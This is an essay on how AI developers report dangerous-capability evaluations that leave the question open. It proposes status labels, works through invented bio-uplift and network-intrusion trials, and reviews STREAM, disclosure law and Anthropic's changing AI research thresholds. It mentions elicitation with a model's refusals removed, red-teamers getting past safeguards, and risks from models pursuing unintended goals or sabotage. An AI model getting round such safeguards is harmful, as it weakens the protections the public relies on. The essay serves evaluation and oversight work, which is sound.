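Each status has a confidence grade showing how well supported it is. Confidence is low if the status rests on one indirect test, or if nobody has checked the elicitation. It is medium if there is one direct, well-run test, or if two different kinds of evidence agree. It is high if a direct test agrees with a different kind of evidence and evaluators have shown that the test detects the capability in a model known to have it. "Confirmed" and "ruled out" should require at least medium confidence. For an untested hypothesis, the grade describes how sure the grader is that no test exists. A developer will usually know whether one exists, but an outsider may not.

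The action status then records what the developer has done, such as "no added safeguards", "precautionary safeguards" or "release withheld". A complete label might read:

> Unresolved, leaning towards absent (5–20%). Medium confidence. Precautionary safeguards in place.

This is about as long as the explanations developers already give.

### Grading two invented results

The hypothesis was that Model A at least doubles the share of inexperienced graduates who can grow a clean yeast culture. Suppose a trial gives 60 graduates internet search alone and another 60 both search and Model A. Twelve succeed with search alone (20%) and 22 with both (37%). The ratio is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 3.4.

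One grader uses only this trial and starts with no view about the size of the effect. A standard approximation then gives a probability of about 39% that the true ratio is at least 2, so the grader chooses "unresolved, no lean". A second grader also uses an identical trial of the previous model, which had 17 successes out of 60 with the model and 12 out of 60 without it. Pooling the two trials gives 39 out of 120 against 24 out of 120, a ratio of 1.6. The probability falls to about 18%, so this grader chooses "unresolved, leaning towards absent".

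Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how relevant the old trial is to the new model. Pooling treats the two models as equally helpful, which is doubtful if the new one is much stronger, but ignoring the old trial discards useful evidence. The best published entry would give a range of roughly 15% to 40%, medium confidence, and the reasons for and against pooling. IARC's rules similarly allow its experts, when they disagree substantially, to publish the alternative interpretations and the relative support for each.

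The disagreement needn't affect the action status, since both estimates are far above the 2% break-even point in the earlier cost calculation.

The second result concerns the hypothesis that Model A, with its refusals removed and given a named set of attack tools, breaks into a particular practice network in at least 5% of runs. The evaluators plan 181 runs and decide in advance to rule this out if the model succeeds four times or fewer. Model A succeeds twice, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 3.4%. A model already known to be good at hacking succeeds regularly with the same tools. One grader records "ruled out within stated limits", with medium confidence.

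Just before publication, someone releases better tools that make another model five times as successful. The same improvement would raise Model A's observed rate from 1.1% to 5.5%, slightly above the threshold. Real attackers will use the new tools, so a second grader prefers "unresolved, leaning towards absent".

Here the first of the two graders seems right about the original hypothesis, because it specified the old tools. The second has raised a new, untested hypothesis. Publishing an entry for each hypothesis is better than weakening the first entry, provided that the untested one is just as prominent. Otherwise a developer could rule out a series of very narrow hypotheses and leave the one that matters off the list.

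### Do more grades give false precision?

Six statuses and three confidence levels may suggest more knowledge than evaluators have. In the yeast example, two careful people put the same result on different sides of a boundary. Readers may also confuse the categories, as they do with the IPCC's terms. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites IARC as an institution whose simplified classes caused problems because it hadn't allowed for how they might confuse people.

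IARC's advisers considered two simplifications and rejected both. Some people found the difference between Groups 2A and 2B unclear, but the advisers kept both groups because the strength of evidence in them is distinctly different. The other suggestion was to grade animal evidence only as "sufficient" or "less than sufficient", since finer distinctions don't affect the overall classification. The advisers kept the full range of grades because it gives readers more complete information.

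That reasoning applies more strongly to AI, where the finer distinctions can affect decisions. "Cannot rule out" can describe a probability of 1% or 60%. In the earlier examples, a developer should add safeguards above 2% and a government should impose its restriction above 40%, so both should act at 60% and neither at 1%. Evaluators may not be able to tell 15% from 25%, but they can often tell 1% from 60%, and using the same label for both hides that difference.

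A more serious problem is that a developer grading its own model could choose "leaning towards absent" whenever the evidence is unclear. The finer scale gives it more room to do this than a plain "cannot rule out" does. But later tests can show that a lean was wrong. If a developer says twenty capabilities are probably absent and later tests find eight of them in the same builds, outsiders will have good reason to distrust its grades. They couldn't judge the developer's record this way if it had only said "cannot rule out", because that grade is compatible with any later result.

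A small study could test whether graders use the scale consistently by giving the same twenty results to several independent graders and counting how often they choose the same status. If they rarely agree on the lean, it would be better to merge the three unresolved statuses and publish only the probability range. Otherwise, it would be better to keep the statuses separate, because readers can merge detailed grades but can't recover a distinction that the developer never published.

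## What should a published finding state, and what may be withheld?

A label such as "unresolved, leaning towards absent" tells readers how a developer grades the evidence, but they can't check the grade without knowing how the tests went. McCaslin and colleagues drew up a list of what those readers need. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they published STREAM in August 2025. It has 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities:

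| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which actor and which harm the test concerns |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and who graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model evaluators tested, and with which tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score and its margin of error |
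| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | How the results led to the conclusion |

Not every criterion applies to every test. A report on a multiple-choice exam, for instance, doesn't need to describe human graders. For each criterion that does apply, a report gets 1 point for giving all or most of the information, 0.5 for only a specified minimum, and 0 for less.

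STREAM covers only how tests are reported. A developer that ran a poor test and described it fully would get full marks, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or the model safe. The total can also mislead, because a report that leaves out the number of test questions loses as many points as one that leaves out what would have changed the developer's mind. The second omission matters more when the tests haven't settled whether the model has the capability.

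### What readers need when a question is open

Readers need to know which scores would rule the capability in or out. For full credit, a developer has to give these scores, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test. In the STREAM example of a troubleshooting exam, the imaginary developer registered its 60% cut-off in advance with an outside body. It also says its main doubt is that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse probably wouldn't involve.

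Even this sample wording leaves out the uncertainty in the score. Suppose Model A answers 57 of 100 such questions correctly. Because 57% is below 60%, the rule as written counts the result as strong evidence against the capability. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the model might well score above 60% on a longer exam of the same kind. If the whole interval had to be below the cut-off, only a score of 50 or lower would count as strong evidence. The developer should therefore say in advance whether its cut-off applies to the score or to the interval.

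Results can conflict, so readers also need to know how much weight each one got. The STREAM sample labels a trial with novices "primary" evidence, red-teaming "important", and two question-and-answer tests "supporting" and "minor". Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 would have been clearer with such a ranking, because readers had to guess how much each of its conflicting virology results counted.

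The criterion on falsification asks what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand. The sample developer would have raised its risk level if at least three of these five things had happened:

- the model beat the average human expert on two or more tests
- it raised novices' success by at least 30 percentage points
- red-teamers got past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
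- the threat rose in a major way in four or more internal scenarios
- most of an expert panel thought stronger safeguards were necessary

This rule is reasonable for assigning a risk level but poor for deciding whether a model has a capability, because the third condition depends on the safeguards. A model could beat the experts and help novices a great deal, yet stay at the lower level because its safeguards held. The list also covers only results that would indicate danger. For an unresolved hypothesis, a developer should publish which results would confirm it and which would rule it out.

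STREAM also asks developers to forecast how much better a model might do over the next three to six months as people find better prompts and tools. Developers who plan to release the weights should also look 12 to 24 months ahead, since they can't take the weights back. The sample developer expects a 1.3-fold improvement on most tasks within three to four months. A model that scores 50% on the troubleshooting exam today would then score 65%. A developer that has just ruled out the capability should therefore warn readers that the result could be out of date by the next quarter.

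The time allowed for interpretation is easy to report. In the sample, the tests finish on 23 December, the team discusses them for two weeks in January, and the model goes on sale on 25 January. The time allowed for testing also matters, because finding nothing in five days is weaker evidence that a capability is absent than finding nothing in a month. Outside evaluators often get very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

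Finally, a report should say whether the people who interpreted the results disagreed. Three of the eight people on the sample safety team object to the conclusion, each for a different reason. Three outside experts then side with the majority by two votes to one, and the company keeps its risk level but agrees to test again sooner. Readers can see from these details that the decision was close. Developers have a reason to leave out dissent, because it would look terrible if the model later caused harm. But people can be expected to disagree about ambiguous evidence, so readers should be a little suspicious of an unresolved finding on which everyone apparently agreed.

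### What three model reports left out

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and all three authors then met to resolve differences. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

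OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions about biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The developers could improve a lot by copying one another. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and 8 were fully met by one or more. For example, of the three developers, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two gave.

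Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out expert scores, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version. A developer can't rule out a capability on the grounds that its model scores below expert level if the model has reached that level, and readers of the original report couldn't tell that it had.

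None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusion. Without an example from Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge, for instance, readers couldn't tell whether its 33 questions called for facts or for plans. The lack of detail on elicitation is worse for an unresolved finding, because readers can't judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak set-up.

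On falsification, Reed and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but they wanted to know how the results would combine. They accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed formula, so they suggest publishing an indicative set of results in advance, without a promise to follow it. This seems like a good compromise, because a developer could still change its mind, but readers would notice and could ask why.

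All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers have since followed it. Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a newer report. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. There has been progress on at least one item, the version tested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, whereas it had used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 for its planning trial.

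Some outside evaluators also report their methods carefully. In its results for an unreleased model, SecureBio names the checkpoint it tested and the reasoning setting it used, and corrects its comparisons for refusals. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on some of the tests, so their uncorrected scores would have reflected their refusals more than their knowledge of biology.

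But in August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still described assessments as "frequently opaque in their implementation" and called for more detail about which attackers they are meant to represent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that is "permissive" rather than a "prescriptive checklist", which may persuade more developers to use it. For unresolved findings, a checklist seems better, because developers have so far not volunteered the most useful items.

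### A complete entry for an invented finding

The entry below applies these ideas to the hypothesis about Model A and yeast. All the results are invented. STREAM was not designed to fully cover trials with people, so the entry adds some details that such a trial needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | With web search on and refusals removed, the build of Model A released on 1 March at least doubles the share of science graduates without laboratory experience who can grow a clean yeast culture in a teaching laboratory within four weeks, compared with similar graduates who have only internet search. |
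| Evidence status | Unresolved, 15–40% likely to be true. Medium confidence. |
| Main test | We randomly assigned 120 graduates to two groups. With Model A, 22 of 60 succeeded (37%). With search alone, 12 of 60 did (20%). The ratio is 1.8 (95% interval 1.0 to 3.4). |
| Criteria, registered before the trial | Confirmed if the whole interval is above 2. Ruled out if the whole interval is below 2. |
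| Power | If Model A gave no help at all, this trial had a 48% chance of ruling out a doubling. |
| Other evidence | In an identical trial of our previous model, 17 of 60 succeeded with it and 12 of 60 without it, a ratio of 1.4 (0.7 to 2.7). On a troubleshooting exam, Model A scored 71% (62% to 80%). A score below 60% would have been strong evidence against the capability. |
| Main doubt | The trial was too small to distinguish a modest effect from a doubling. We also have no evidence on how well success with yeast predicts success with a dangerous organism. |
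| Disagreement | One reviewer pooled both trials and chose "leaning towards absent" (18%). Another used only the new trial and chose "no lean" (39%). |
| Time for interpretation | 14 days |
| Action status | Precautionary safeguards in place: the public version refuses requests for detailed culture protocols, and a classifier checks its answers. |
| Forecast | Better tools could raise success rates within six months. We expect our next model to be more helpful than this one. |
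| Withheld | How we removed the refusals. A government institute has read the method, repeated it, and confirms that the model then refused fewer than 1% of requests. |
| Next test | A trial with 300 graduates in each group, starting in May |
| Review date | 1 September, or sooner if the trial finishes or we change the model's tools |

A developer could have written instead, "We cannot rule out that Model A helps novices with laboratory work." This would be true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the developer thinks a doubling is less likely than not, or how little the trial could rule out. The trial would have been inconclusive more than half the time even if the model were useless, so this result alone is not much reason for alarm.

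Unlike the one-line version, the full entry also lets readers calculate the probability of whatever improvement they consider dangerous. For someone who thinks a 1.5-fold improvement would already be dangerous, the same counts and the approximation that gave 39% for a doubling give a probability of about 74% for at least that much improvement. This reader would want stronger safeguards than one who worries only about a doubling.

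Publishing the design of the next trial lets outsiders criticise it before the developer pays to run it. With 300 people in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if the true ratio is 1.3. If the true ratio is 1.8, as the first trial suggests, the chance is about 11%. A reader could reasonably object that such a large, expensive trial will probably leave the question open, and suggest a design in which more participants in both groups succeed.

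The entry separates the exam from the trial because they support different kinds of claim, and Model A's exam score is only a preliminary screening signal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal from Amazon's Nova team, similarly recommends setting thresholds in advance and clearly distinguishing such signals from confirmed findings of risk.

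The main drawback is length, since a developer with a dozen open hypotheses would need a dozen such tables, and few people would read them all. The developer could put the short labels in the report's summary and the full entries in an appendix. Writing the entries shouldn't take long, since anyone who has run the trial properly already has the information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria, and many took only a few sentences.

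### What to leave out, and who should check it

Some of this information would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples: details on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details on completing a critical step in an attack, and little-known information about particular pathogens. Methods for getting past a model's safeguards are sensitive for the same reason.

Often a developer can remove the dangerous part and publish the rest. In one STREAM example, the sample question and answer omit the pathogen's name and all specifics of how to modify it. In place of the laboratory steps, the published answer gives only their number and rough length. Readers can still see that the test requires a long, detailed protocol rather than a single fact. The developer also says that the question is about average in difficulty for the test, so readers know the developer hasn't picked an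 unusually easy or hard one.

Developers may also keep questions private so that they don't end up in a future model's training data. This is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single question carries much less risk.

When removing a few words isn't enough, the developer can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement, called an attestation, in its report. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for withholding sensitive details that such a body has attested to.

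The value of an attestation depends on what the body checked. A statement that it received the documents is nearly worthless. A statement that it repeated the test on 20 of the questions and got similar scores is much more useful, though it doesn't mean the body agrees with the developer's conclusion. The body should therefore state what it saw, what it repeated, how long it had, and whether it agrees with the evidence status. It should also state whether the developer had to approve the wording, as OpenAI did with METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

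In STREAM's sample report, the developer lists unpublished tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence that the model didn't belong in a higher risk category. Six government biosecurity experts reviewed the assessment and agreed with the category, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

An outside body also needs enough access to check the claim. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings and get substantial information. At the highest, they have full access and can train the model further. The lowest level is enough to repeat an exam. To confirm that a developer has drawn out a model's full ability, a body would probably need to try its own training and tools, which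 requires more than the lowest level.

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, reading rooms on company premises, and records of who opened which file. These precautions take staff time, and a company rushing to release a model may have little to spare. An attestation that covers only the few withheld details would take less staff time than a full outside evaluation.

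Developers have much less reason to withhold the evidence status. An attacker who reads that a capability is 15–40% likely learns little that they couldn't learn by trying the model. Results for individual steps are more sensitive, because they could show an attacker where the model is most useful. A developer could publish the combined score and have an outside body confirm the results for each step.

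### What the law requires

The European Union and California now have rules about what developers must report, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce against them from August 2026.

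Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, and again when certain conditions are met. They must also run lighter tests along the way, for instance after a set amount of training. Before release, they must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report must explain how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks.

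The Code also covers each developer's safety framework, the policy that contains its thresholds. Developers must review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. They must record how and why they changed it, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, they must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current ones, and explain the uncertainties. This estimate is close to the forecast that STREAM asks for.

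The Code requires developers to add safeguards if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", so a developer that can't decide whether a risk is acceptable has to act. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise placed the burden of proof on showing that risks are acceptable. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. These provisions govern how developers must respond to a risk, but don't require them to label the evidence as inconclusive, although it would be hard to explain the risk analysis honestly in a Model Report without saying so.

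California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers making less than $500 million have lighter duties.

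Large developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, so the public might never hear of an unresolved finding about a model that a company uses only internally.

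SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the developer of Model A had run the same trial with a dangerous capability and announced that the model "does not double novices' success". With an interval from 1.0 to 3.4, that would seem misleading. "The model did not meet our criterion for confirming the capability" would be literally true, and a court might accept it, even though many readers would take it as an all-clear.

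The section on reporting doesn't mention inconclusive results. On its plainest reading, a developer must summarise such a result and must not present it as a clean one, but doesn't have to call it unresolved. This duty covers only assessments the developer made under its own framework, so a developer that never ran a test has no result to summarise. It also applies when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, so new evidence about an unchanged model doesn't by itself require a new report.

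A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where companies can always stay silent. It is weaker for the reports, because large developers have to publish those summaries, though they could make them vaguer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so fear of the fine probably won't change much by itself.

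The law also makes it an offence for a developer to break its own framework. This may reward vague frameworks, because it is hard to accuse a developer of ignoring a score that crosses its threshold if it never said what that score was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The paper found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, and the law doesn't make clear what would count as a violation.

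SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. STREAM calls for an outside body to confirm that the hidden material supports the published conclusion, but this part of SB 53 does not. A developer can easily add such an attestation to the explanation that SB 53 requires.

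The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that New York was still considering its own bill when California's governor signed SB 53. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. No developer has had to report under it yet, so it is not yet known how companies will describe unresolved findings there.

Lawmakers who want developers to report inconclusive results as inconclusive could add one sentence to any of these rules. It would require a developer to state, for each capability threshold in its framework, whether its model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may or may not have reached it.

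## How is an unresolved hypothesis tracked from one model to the next?

The entry for Model A has a review date of 1 September, but the developer may have replaced Model A by then. Readers can use the old finding to judge the new model only if the developer asks the same question about both and publishes both answers. Anthropic has spent two years trying to judge whether its models can automate AI research and has documented the effort in detail, but many of its answers are hard to compare because the question kept changing.

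### One question for two models

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, according to its log of policy updates. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them.

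Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule much out, so the decision depended on a staff survey. The model counted as below the threshold if most employees surveyed thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job, and most thought it gave them less than a threefold uplift.

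Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but thought this rule did little to show it. He argued that if a quarter of the employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be a lot of evidence that it might, yet the model could still pass. In a survey of 20 people, the rule allows up to 9 to say that it can. Greenblatt wanted a lower cut-off, the exact questions, and respondents who had used the model for more than a week or two. He also wanted harder tests, with tasks that take a person a week or two.

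He added that he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. Part of his confidence came from assuming that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models. This is a reasonable way to judge a new model, but it works only if the judgments about the earlier models were sound.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 either. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This was close to Greenblatt's complaint. Anthropic also chose to publish a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6.

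The answers for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are comparable because the threshold was the same. Both answers were "no", but Anthropic was less sure with Opus 4.6 that it could rule the capability out.

### Three new wordings in five months

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy, partly because of the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removes the threshold for entry-level research work. A model now crosses the AI research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

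A "no" to the new question is little evidence about the old one. A model might do everything a junior researcher does without bringing progress close to double speed, for instance because experiments have to wait for computing power. Anthropic had just found the old question increasingly hard to answer, and its policy no longer required an answer.

The second change came in April, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is for a developer's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic explained that the doubling refers to the pace of progress,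 not the productivity of its researchers, which could double without doubling progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace more than doubles a year's gains. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would improve about 81-fold at twice the pace.

The second route also broadened the question, which in February concerned what a single model could do. From April it could also concern how fast the whole company was progressing or expected to progress.

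In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Good ideas are running out, so without AI they would now gain only 6, but with AI they gain 12. The pace has doubled under the April wording, because 12 is twice 6, but not under the July wording, because 12 is only 1.2 times the old pace of 10.

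Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example AI might only be offsetting a slowdown. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the same model could meet the April wording but not the July wording.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed in May, in version 3.3. Until then, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing get weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

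The threshold now requires more help from the model but less damage, so neither version is stricter overall. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing its specialist might meet only the old version, while one that replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, might meet only the new one. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold therefore can't be compared directly with its findings from before May.

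### How the answer became "met"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR checked this estimate with access to the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed".

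The published estimates then rose quickly. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card, and about 1.9 from METR in November. These estimates used different data, so they don't necessarily show a steady climb. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

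METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and its baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace before October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, progress without AI would have been slower and the true ratio would be higher. But METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the evidence as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed". The evidence makes this credible but doesn't exclude a ratio well below two.

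The same investigation casts more doubt on the old survey rule. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because a person can become more productive without the whole company progressing equally faster. The old rule, which Opus 4.5 passed, required most answers to be below three, so the newer model would have failed it if most staff had given answers near 12.

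In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The words "observe or expect", which Anthropic added in April, allow for this.

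Acting on expectations makes sense here, because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after it has happened. But Anthropic doesn't state in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. So readers can't tell what evidence would show the expectation was wrong.

This table brings together the main answers:

| Date | Question | Subject | Anthropic's answer | Comparable with the row above? |
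|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Can it automate entry-level research? | Opus 4.5 | No | |
| 10 February 2026 | Same | Opus 4.6 | No, but increasingly hard to rule out | Yes |
| August 2026 | Has AI doubled the pace of progress? | Models up to 15 July | No, less than double | No, the wording changed |
| September 2026 | Same | Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the pace | Barely, since 1.7 would fit both answers |
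| 9 November 2026 | Same | Mythos 5.2 | No, but uncertain | Partly, since this row gives no number |
| 10 November 2026 | Same | Future models and the overall pace | Yes | No, the subject changed |

The table shows that Anthropic found it harder and harder to rule out one capability, then replaced the question, and now expects the answer to the new question to be yes. It does not show that Anthropic's models learned to automate research within a year, although the first and last rows alone could give that impression.

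### How drug regulators follow a suspicion

Drug regulators also have to keep track of suspicions that may take months to settle. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls such a suspicion a signal: information suggesting that a medicine may have a new side effect, or that a known one has changed, which is strong enough to justify checking. Its guidance on signal management, Module IX of its *Guideline on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* (2017), sets out how a signal moves from one stage to the next:

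| Stage | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a pattern in reports, studies or other data | The EMA, a national agency or the drug company |
| Validation | They check that there is enough evidence to justify further analysis | Usually whoever found the signal |
| Confirmation | A designated reviewer decides, within 30 days, whether the EMA's safety committee should look at it | A lead country or a member of the committee |
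| Assessment | The committee weighs the evidence and may ask the company for more, with a deadline | The committee, with a lead reviewer |
| Closure | The committee recommends an action, such as a new warning, a study or only routine monitoring | The committee |

"Confirmation" here means only that the signal deserves a full assessment. In the status scale for AI, "confirmed" means that evaluators have found the capability, so a developer that adopted this process would need another name for this stage.

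The committee can also extend a signal review to related products. In July 2023 it was reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide (the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy) and liraglutide. It extended the review to other drugs that work in the same way. In April 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, but it told the companies to keep monitoring. Anyone can follow such cases, because the EMA publishes the committee's recommendations and a running list of the signals the committee has discussed since 2012.

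A hypothesis about an AI model is harder to track than one about a drug because AI models change from one version to the next. Test results for Opus 4.6, for example, are only indirect evidence about Opus 5.5. AI developers could copy the European Medicines Agency's stages, named owners and deadlines, but they also need rules for carrying a finding over from one model to the next.

### What a register would contain

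A register could combine these rules in one public list of open hypotheses. The following design is this reference's own proposal. For the hypothesis about growing yeast, with an invented successor called Model B, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BIO-07, wording 1 |
| Fixed wording | The full yeast hypothesis, with "this build" in place of "the build of Model A released on 1 March" |
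| Owner | The head of biology testing, with a named outside reviewer |
| Model A, 1 March | Unresolved, 15–40% likely, from a trial with 120 graduates |
| Model B, 1 July | Untested, 24–46% likely, inherited from Model A |
| Events that force a review | A significantly more capable model, a major new tool, new trial results, a theft of the weights |
| Expiry | 1 September for both models |
| Change log | 1 March: opened. 1 July: added Model B, with no change to the wording. |

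A hypothesis keeps the same identifier for as long as the question stays the same. If the developer changes the wording, the new version becomes, for example, "BIO-07, wording 2", and the old version remains visible with its last answer. Otherwise a developer could remove an awkward open question by rephrasing it.

The developer should also grade at least one model under both wordings. Similarly, when statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they price the old and new baskets in the same month so that they can join the two series. For AI R&D-4, the developer would have had to keep asking about entry-level research for at least one model after the policy stopped requiring it. If the same model got "no, but close" under the old wording and "no, far from it" under the new one, readers would know that the new threshold was higher.

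If evaluators confirmed a capability in one model, they should start by presuming that its successor has it too, unless the successor is smaller or the developer has deliberately removed the capability. If they ruled the capability out, the successor is still untested for it, and the old result is only a starting point.

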